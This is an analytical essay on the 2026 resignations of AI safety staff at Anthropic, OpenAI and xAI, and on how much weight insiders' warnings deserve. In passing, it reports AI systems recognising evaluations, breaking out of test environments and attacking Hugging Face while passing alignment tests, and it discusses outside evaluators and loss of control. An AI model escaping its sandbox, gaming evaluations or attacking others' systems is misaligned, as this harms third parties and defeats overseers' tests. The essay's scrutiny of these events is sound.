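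Some researchers object to reserving any fixed share of resources for safety because safety work needs capable models. Nobody could study how models hide their intentions until some models were able to. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, changed its strategy in December 2025 partly because stronger models had given it better problems to work on. On this view, some of what companies spend on capability also helps safety. The argument is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the strongest existing models, but a much weaker reason to train the next one quickly, since researchers are still far from understanding the models they have.

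A second objection is that the field could not use the money. A third of the 11,000 employees in Olson's count would be about 3,700 people, six times the number that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found in the entire field. The proposals concern research budgets rather than total staff, so fewer people would be needed, but new researchers would still need experienced supervisors. Extra computing power is easier to use, and Superalignment's researchers repeatedly asked for more and were refused. Outside research could also use more money. OpenAI received over 1,000 applications for a $2 million programme on AI and mental health, or less than $2,000 per application.

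The hardest objection to answer is that safety spending may fund the wrong research. One reviewer for the index argued that companies rely too heavily on interpretability, because "detection is not prevention". If the reviewer is right, a company that doubled its interpretability team would increase the share of its resources devoted to safety but gain little protection. A smaller team of evaluators with the power to delay a release might reduce the risk more, yet add little to a count of safety staff or computing.

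## The departures of early 2026 and what a resignation can show

Because AI companies don't publish how much staff or computing power they give to safety, outsiders often look to resignations for clues. In the week of 9 February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril", Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising, and two co-founders left xAI about a day apart. A month later, Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over an agreement with the US Department of Defense.

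People who leave make different kinds of claim. They may report a fact they know firsthand, such as the size of a team. They may say the company has its priorities wrong, a judgment that depends partly on their values. Or they may predict harm, which nobody can confirm until later. Someone who has worked at a company for years knows far more of the facts than outsiders do, but is often only slightly better at predicting what will happen.

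### Sharma's letter

Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from its formation in early 2025. He had studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and had developed defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism. On 9 February he posted on X his letter to colleagues explaining his decision to resign.

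CNN (2026) found only vague references to Anthropic in Sharma's letter. In the most pointed of them, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also described "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. He wrote about several connected crises, including AI, and planned to study poetry. The letter has four footnotes and ends with a poem, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked it for saying so little.

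Sharma was reporting his own experience, but he named no decision, date or person. Readers could not tell whether he meant, for example, Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause or a routine argument about which research to fund, and Anthropic had no specific claim to answer. It told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's research, and that he was neither the head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. That was a fair correction to some headlines, but the leader of one research team can still see whether a company acts on its values.

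Sharma may have left out examples because of confidentiality or loyalty to colleagues, or because his reasons for leaving were mostly personal. His letter is good evidence that a well-placed researcher was unhappy, but very weak evidence about how Anthropic handles safety.

### Hitzig's forecast about advertising

Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI, where she guided safety policies and helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on the day OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT and explained why in a New York Times essay that week. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they believed it had no hidden agenda. In her view, advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had said.

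She did not object to ads as such, since models are expensive to run. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook, which in its early days promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies but did not keep those promises for long. She proposed that OpenAI use profits from some customers to subsidize others, accept binding independent oversight, or place users' data in a trust with a legal duty to act in their interests.

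OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News' request for comment for *AI safety shake-up*. Altman had defended ads as a way to offer AI to people who cannot afford a subscription. This is a good reason to have ads, but it leaves open whether they will change how OpenAI behaves. Two years earlier, he had called them a "last resort", as Tangermann recalled in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*.

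Hitzig's forecast was specific enough to check against what OpenAI did next. OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. During the test, ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It also said it would expand the programme as its safeguards matured.

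Southern (2026) reported in the Search Engine Journal article *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August. The new rules allowed ads for health insurance, supplements, medical tests and hospitals, among other things, but still banned political ads and most ads for legal services. Southern also noted that OpenAI had updated its February announcement three times without removing the statement that ruled out ads near regulated topics. OpenAI loosened one of its limits within six months, as Hitzig had feared, although it had never promised to keep that limit permanently.

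OpenAI's rules on personal data, by contrast, became stricter. In the February test, it chose ads using a person's past chats as well as the current topic. By the end of August, it planned to ask users to opt in before using their wider activity, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Otherwise, it would use only the current topic and a few details such as rough location and device. OpenAI opened direct ad sales across Europe that same day. European privacy law often requires consent for this kind of targeting, so the law may explain the change just as well as restraint does.

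The incentive that worried Hitzig has grown. Less than 200 days after launch, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform, which covered 89 countries, according to the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

None of this shows that OpenAI manipulates its users, which was Hitzig's most serious fear. Outsiders could test part of that fear by putting the same questions to accounts with and without ads and comparing the answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) already analyses who sees the ads, so large studies of them are feasible. But Hitzig also suspected that OpenAI was starting to compromise its principles to keep people using ChatGPT for longer. To check that, someone would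 need to see the company's targets for its product teams.

### Kalinowski and the Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 Anthropic clashed with the Defense Department because the company would not let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI then agreed to supply its models for the department's classified networks. Kalinowski, who had led work on robotics and hardware at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned on 7 March.

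She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". According to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she complained that OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining the limits on use. She praised Altman and the team, and stressed that she was criticising the process.

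OpenAI replied that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and set two red lines, against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI was defending the terms of the deal, but Kalinowski had objected to the process of reaching them, which could have been rushed even if the terms were sensible.

Altman had already conceded part of her point. He said the rollout appeared "opportunistic and sloppy", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*. He had reason to deny this, so his admission is better evidence than another critic's agreement would be. But he was describing how the rollout looked, which doesn't establish how long OpenAI's leaders had discussed surveillance or weapons beforehand. Even with a full record of their meetings, reasonable people might disagree about whether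 they had deliberated enough.

### The exits from xAI

By 11 February, xAI had lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers in a few weeks, according to their public posts (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). The co-founders were Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. With their departures, half of the 12 founders had left. By mid-March only two remained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

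Their reasons varied. One founder had left for health reasons, another to start a venture capital firm and a third to join OpenAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had just taken over xAI, and some of those who left were using money from the merger to start their own companies. Musk said that he had reorganised xAI to speed up its growth, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", so some of the departures may not have been voluntary. Ba, who was in charge of safety, thanked Musk and promised to stay close to the team. He made no complaint, so his exit provides no evidence about safety at xAI.

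Other former employees said much more. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on interviews with more than half a dozen people who had worked at xAI or at Musk's social network, X. Two people told the Post that xAI's safety team, which was supposed to prevent harms such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Olson later also estimated xAI's safety staff at two or three, but she may have taken the number from the Post, so her estimate doesn't necessarily confirm it.

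The Post's sources also said that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. In December xAI built its image editor into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images over the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok. His statement could be true even if the estimates are right, since an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

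This warning is the best supported of those staff made in this period. It concerned a particular harm, which then happened in public. The Post also obtained documents that fit its sources' account of the company's priorities, including a waiver for staff to accept work with sexual material and instructions for Grok's companion characters to hold users' attention. The main weakness is that the sources described their warnings after the scandal, when people tend to remember having been clearer than they were. The Post did not quote the messages.

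Another former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship, according to *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* in The Verge. This is an exaggeration, since even the Post's sources counted two or three people working on safety. He also complained that xAI only copied what its rivals had done a year earlier, so frustration with the product may have affected his view of the rest of the company.

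Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's questions. MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reports that Musk answered accusations that he was dismantling the safety department by saying "everyone's job is safety". He argued that a separate department was a powerless body for reassuring outsiders, and that Tesla and SpaceX managed without one. Superalignment's struggle for computing power supports his point that safety departments can be powerless. But regulators can order Tesla to recall its cars and can ground SpaceX's rockets, whereas no American regulator had similar power over Grok. xAI itself also began hiring for its safety team after the image scandal.

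Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has taken his complaint to court. He says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Kim stands to gain if the court believes him. But if the case continues, both sides may have to produce documents and testify under oath, as OpenAI's leaders did in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

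### Evidence that would settle the claims

The companies could settle most of these disputes from their own files.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma: Anthropic found it hard to act on its values | First-hand, but unspecific | An example, with a document or a colleague to confirm it |
| Hitzig: advertising will lead OpenAI to override its rules | Forecast | Successive versions of the rules; comparisons of answers with and without ads; internal targets for time spent in ChatGPT |
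| Kalinowski: OpenAI deliberated too little about the Pentagon deal | Judgement of priorities | Dated drafts of the contract and its limits; a list of who reviewed them |
| Former staff: xAI had two or three people on safety | First-hand fact | Staff lists for 2025 |
| Former staff: X's managers received warnings about sexual images | First-hand fact | The original messages |
| Former employee: Musk sees safety as censorship | Judgement of another person's motives | Musk's instructions to engineers about Grok's restrictions |

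A second witness strengthens a claim only if they learned of the matter independently. Two engineers who both attended a meeting are better evidence than ten who heard about it from one of them. When newspapers don't name their sources, readers usually can't tell whether those sources learned of the matter independently.

### How many people would leave anyway

People leave every company, so a few departures from a safety team may mean nothing. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), from the venture capital firm SignalFire, found that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic loses about 11% of its staff a year, OpenAI 18% and Meta 20%. These figures cover all kinds of staff, and safety researchers may leave at different rates.

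Suppose a safety team has 100 members, loses 20 a year and replaces them. That is one departure every two and a half weeks on average. If people decide independently, two or more will leave in the same week about three times a year by chance alone, and there is a 31% chance that three or more will leave in the same week at least once in the year. If five companies each have such a team, the chance that at least one of them has a week with three or more departures rises to 84%. A journalist who follows all five can therefore expect to write about a sudden exodus in most years, even if nothing has gone wrong at any of them.

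Real departures bunch together more than this, because people wait for a bonus or for shares to vest, or follow a friend who has left. News reports bunch together too. OpenAI dismissed the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister in early January, but the Wall Street Journal reported it in the same week that Sharma and Hitzig left and OpenAI's Mission Alignment team closed, so readers saw a single wave.

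Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four companies. At departure rates between Anthropic's and OpenAI's, about one of them would leave each week. It was therefore unremarkable that two researchers left in the second week of February, although few people who leave publish their reasons in the New York Times. Tech Brew accepted that turnover at technology companies is normal but said that so many prominent exits at once pointed to "a bigger ethical problem". The timing is very weak evidence of such a problem, so the case for one has to rest on what the people who left said.

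Some losses are too large to dismiss this way. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that about 14 of 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left. At OpenAI's usual rate, a group of that size would lose five or six people in a year, and the chance of losing 14 would be well under 1%. Over two years it would lose about ten, and losing 14 would be much less surprising. At xAI, five of the 11 founders who remained in early 2025 left within about a year, and more soon followed. At OpenAI's rate, the chance of losing at least five in that first year was about 3%. Something unusual was clearly happening at xAI, but we cannot tell from the numbers whether people left over safety or because of a merger, a reorganisation and a product that lagged behind its rivals.

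A better test would compare safety researchers with other researchers at the same company. If 30% of the safety researchers and 15% of the others left in a year, neither the job market nor a share sale would easily explain the gap. The companies could publish those two percentages without revealing anything about their models.

### How whistleblowers fare in other industries

Research on fraud gives some reason to take insiders seriously. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in *Occupational Fraud 2024* that tips exposed 43% of nearly 2,000 cases, and that about half of the tips came from employees. Employees therefore exposed about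 a fifth of the frauds in each sample, although the second sample consists largely of cases in which people stole from their employers.

Many employees suffer for speaking up. Of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, 82% involved an allegation that the company had dismissed the person, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Those cases were frauds large enough to make the news. In the Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey* (2013), 21% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, but most of them had probably raised smaller matters with a manager. A researcher who publicly accuses a frontier AI company is more like the employees Dyck and colleagues studied.

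NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines, found in its 2024 benchmark report that its typical customer substantiated 45% of the complaints it received the previous year. The other 55% were not all false. Some could not be proved either way, and the employer was usually judging a complaint about itself. Many complaints also concern harassment or quarrels between colleagues, which can come down to one person's word against another's.

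These studies apply best to claims an investigator could check, such as the size of xAI's safety team. They are of little use for judging Hitzig's forecast or Sharma's fears for the world. Someone can report an invoice for goods that never arrived without being able to predict how a technology will develop, and nobody has a comparable record of how often departing AI researchers' predictions come true.

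### People who leave without a word

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July 2026 without a public statement. Outsiders learned of it the next month, when an anonymous source told the Financial Times that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had not replaced her (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI's Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn’t Replaced*). Her silence doesn't show whether she left because she objected to something or because she wanted a different job.

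Staff can have good financial and professional reasons to keep quiet. CNN noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A public offering can make equity far more valuable and easier to sell, which gives staff more money to lose in a dispute with the company. Someone who plans to start a company may need investors who also back their former employer. Some of the Post's sources feared professional retribution. A former xAI employee said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

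Rewards can overcome some of this reluctance. In health care, where federal law can give whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. An AI researcher who reports a rushed safety test gets no such share, because the report recovers no money for the government.

But most people who say nothing may be quiet because they have no complaint, not because they are afraid. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that most people at these companies still believed they could steer the technology without serious damage to society. Platformer found in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there remained in high demand.

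It is weaker evidence that the companies are safe, because departures change who is left to ask. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave, which removes the strongest pressure for improvement. If ten worried researchers resign from a team of 50 and the company replaces them with ten optimists, the next staff survey will look better even if the models have not changed.

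### Whether warnings are a form of marketing

Some critics suspect that warnings about AI are advertisements for it, since a product that might threaten humanity must be powerful. CNN observed that AI executives have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. In the same week, Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the AI company HyperWrite, published a post about how AI would transform people's jobs, in which he compared the moment to the eve of the pandemic. Axios reported that the post drew 56 million views in 36 hours. Shumer may have believed everything he wrote, but he sells AI, and his post gave readers who believed him a reason to buy it.

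The charge fits the departing staff less well. Hitzig's essay would make a reader trust ChatGPT less with personal matters, and Kalinowski's post made OpenAI look careless to customers and recruits. The accounts of xAI's safety team were bad publicity for Grok. Sharma's warning is closer to the kind the critics have in mind, but he said he was leaving to study poetry.

People who resign can still gain attention, funding or a job with a competitor by issuing a warning, and competitors can profit from the warning without having any part in it. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials the weekend before Hitzig's essay appeared, with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Her criticism helped Anthropic's campaign, but the strength of her argument about incentives does not depend on that campaign.

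## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

Seven months after Sharma's letter, another Anthropic researcher, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon, left the company and was much blunter about why. He worked on pretraining, in which a model first learns from an enormous quantity of text. On 8 September 2026 he posted on X that he had spent three years doing this research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By "self-improving" he meant AI systems building better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

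### What he saw and what he predicted

According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives soften this in the press.

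Coxon's colleagues could have contradicted these claims about what they thought, but several Anthropic employees publicly agreed, including the head of alignment science. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The question set no deadline, so the result supports Coxon's claim that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not the part about the end of the decade.

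Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or hiding a test result. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that Coxon never called the safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. These concessions make the rest of his account easier to believe, because someone who wanted to do Anthropic as much damage as possible would not have made them.

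Coxon described some of what he had seen at work. He said models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". In October he told the New York City Council that AI wrote most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". He described his last work at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself.

Coxon's remark about code is the most useful thing he said, because a company could check it. It could use its records to find what share of changes went in without a person reading them, and whether that share was rising. Coxon gave no figures, and one researcher sees only part of a large company's code.

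His other claims are forecasts. He expected that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", and he told the council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of them. Pretraining researchers see new models long before the public does, so his view of how fast models are improving deserves some weight. It is much less clear that his job helped him predict whether people will be able to control them, because he did not work on alignment.

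### How much he knew and what he gave up

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two. Either way, he spent most of his three years at OpenAI and had little time to learn how Anthropic's leaders make decisions. That would seriously weaken an accusation that they mishandled a particular release, but it matters less for his claim that they feel compelled to race, because they say something similar in public.

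Coxon left Anthropic with no equity, because staff must stay six months before any of it vests. By the dates he gave, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. That is a good answer to the suspicion that warnings about AI are advertisements for it. He still held equity in OpenAI, which might gain if its rival suffered, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he was not trying to impress another AI company.

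Coxon planned the publicity. Paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal published an article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. People often plan publicity for important announcements, and it has no bearing on whether he was right.

### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed.

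The day before, Amodei (2026) had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he did not propose that Anthropic stop. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, including at Anthropic. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a misaligned group of agents would do, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

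In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gave his reasons for Anthropic to keep developing powerful AI. Many companies and governments can build it, and its danger depends heavily on how they do so. If Anthropic withdrew, its researchers and customers would go elsewhere, and less careful developers would probably release similar models at nearly the same time. By staying, Anthropic can publish safety methods that others adopt, show the public what the risks are, and get companies to compete on safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

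He calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Another advantage is access to the models themselves. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying alignment on the models of the time was like learning human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens. Carefully built models could also help defend against carelessly built ones.

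This argument can hold even if Anthropic is unsafe, because it requires only that the world be less dangerous with Anthropic than without it. Amodei can therefore accept most of what Coxon says about the danger and keep building AI.

Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", and he thought this reasoning was part of the problem. Any company can believe this about its rivals. OpenAI's founders had similar worries about Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build a more careful company. Each time, people worried about a race added another competitor to it. Coxon also told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how reckless their rivals are, they will also overestimate how much good they do by staying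 in front.

Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The disagreement is therefore about which effect is larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic. Its methods and example lower this by four percentage points, but each year by which it speeds up the field adds three, because safety researchers have less time. Anthropic then lowers the risk to 19% if it brings dangerous models forward by one year, but raises it to 22% if it brings them forward by two.

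Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei believes Anthropic's track record shows the strategy was right, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence that the company is sincere, but they can't show what would have happened if it had never existed.

The argument also changes when the careful company is winning. A company that has fallen behind can reasonably say that slowing down would only remove it from the race, but one with a lead of several months could spend those months on safety without being overtaken. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was beating OpenAI commercially and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The share sale in November raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

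### Slowing down or stopping

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's warning did not tell people what to do about it. This is a little unfair, because Coxon wrote in his sixth post that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", although he did not explain who would impose the ban or how anyone would verify it. In another post he objected to a private company launching the final stage of AI development from its Slack, an office messaging service.

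Amodei's proposal was milder. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means giving companies enough time to align and protect their models, and having outsiders confirm that they have done so. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
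2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law might get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. Outside testers typically get about two weeks with a finished model. These evaluators would also see how Anthropic trains it, which could be a great improvement. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, though the evaluators are there at Anthropic's invitation and lack a bank supervisor's legal authority.

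Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". This underrates the evaluators, who could badly embarrass the company. But Anthropic still decides its own pace, and Coxon's main objection was to private companies making that decision alone. Karpf likewise asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. In November, Amodei partly addressed this objection by outlining a law that would require outside evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

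### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a stricter rule. It sorted models by level of danger and listed the protections each level required. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its protections. It made this promise without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

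In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the stronger measures are mostly in the second group. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

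This applies the argument for having a careful company at the frontier to a single promise. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had rivals, and it made the promise anyway. The promise required a pause only if Anthropic lacked protections that it had itself called necessary, so a company confident of having them in time would have given up little by keeping the promise. The change is easiest to understand if Anthropic had come to think that it might have to pause.

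The policy's history partly supports the Race to the Top. Anthropic published the first such framework and competition led many rivals to follow, which is about the strongest example Amodei could cite. But competition did not preserve the most demanding promise in these frameworks, the promise to pause, and several of those rivals have also retreated from it.

Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it has paused some work. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company suspended some evaluations while it added monitoring, after its models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. The company also said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop".

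But that last assurance depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Under the 2023 policy, an employee who thought the company should pause could point to a protection that the company had promised but did not have in place. Now the same employee would have to persuade the leaders that safe AI was impossible, or at least that continuing with this model was too dangerous.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

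Critics made the dropped promise one of their main charges against Anthropic when it went public. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and the public "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

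The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist; the computer scientist Judea Pearl; the psychologist Steven Pinker; and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Max Tegmark, who wants to ban the development of superintelligence for now, signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed.

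The coalition is impressively broad, but its members had different reasons to sign. Someone who wants AI development to stop and someone who wants it to go faster can both dislike a company that claims special authority to manage the danger. Some also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes models that compete with Anthropic's. None of the people named on the statement's website lists a past or present job at Anthropic, so their signatures show how the company looks to well-informed outsiders and add no new facts about what happens inside it.

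According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety charged that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the pause is correct except for the word "quietly", since Anthropic explained the change publicly. The charge about investors describes a real conflict of interest. A company can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from having it first, but its shareholders will have invested to get that profit.

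Amodei's November essay answers some of this criticism, whether or not he meant it as a reply. He writes that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercial models, and his proposed speed limits would restrict the self-improvement that the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic is selling to investors. A company that only wanted a reputation for safety would have little reason to ask for such a law. But the proposal places no limits on Anthropic until a legislature passes it. Supporting some rules also doesn't disprove the charge about lobbying, because a company can campaign for one bill and try to weaken another.

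The statement also does not quite contradict Anthropic's own argument, because the company could be the most careful of the leading developers and still not be safe. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute ranked it first in its July index but gave it a D+ for existential safety. Anthropic's critics make the more serious point that a reputation for being the most careful helps the company raise money to develop AI faster. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported ten days later that the company was losing allies in the movement that had helped create it.

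### The audience and the politicians

Coxon's announcement drew far more views than any earlier resignation. According to paddo, his posts passed 100 million views overnight and 169 million by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. One person may see a post several times, so the number of people reached may be lower.

Paddo credits the colleagues who agreed with Coxon. They and the timing probably both helped. Leike and Sharma had resigned before any AI company had admitted that its models had broken into other people's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted this in the summer of 2026, about a week apart, so Coxon's readers had already seen a small version of what he was warning about.

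The effect on legislation is harder to establish. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but paddo reports that he was already drafting it. Senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell". Amodei's first essay came out four days after the resignation. That is very little time to decide to let outside evaluators into the company, so Anthropic had probably been working on the plan before Coxon left, though his posts ensured that more people would read the essay.

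### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October Coxon testified before all 51 members of the New York City Council, which was considering 10 bills to regulate AI in the city. He appeared voluntarily, but the council had subpoenaed two other witnesses, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in June. Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also answered questions, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026).

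Of the former researchers, Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, which he said "could end in human extinction", and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". The four companies' representatives could not say how large the worst-case risk was.

This contrast may mean less than it appears to, because no accepted method exists for calculating such a probability, and the researchers' figures are personal estimates of events they may define differently. A policy employee who declines to guess may be more careful than a researcher who gives a figure. Still, Anthropic's head of alignment science had publicly given his own estimate a month earlier, so staff at the company do make such estimates. If the companies believe that nobody can estimate the risk, they have no basis for telling the public that it is acceptably small.

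SpaceXAI (xAI's name since its merger with SpaceX) ignored a subpoena and sent nobody. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said she would go to court.

Kokotajlo repeated much of what he had told the Senate five days earlier, but he added that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. If he is right, OpenAI's ordinary tests gave it little warning. This supports Coxon's worry about racing more directly than anything Coxon reported seeing at Anthropic, because a company that cannot trust its tests needs more time to check its models in other ways.

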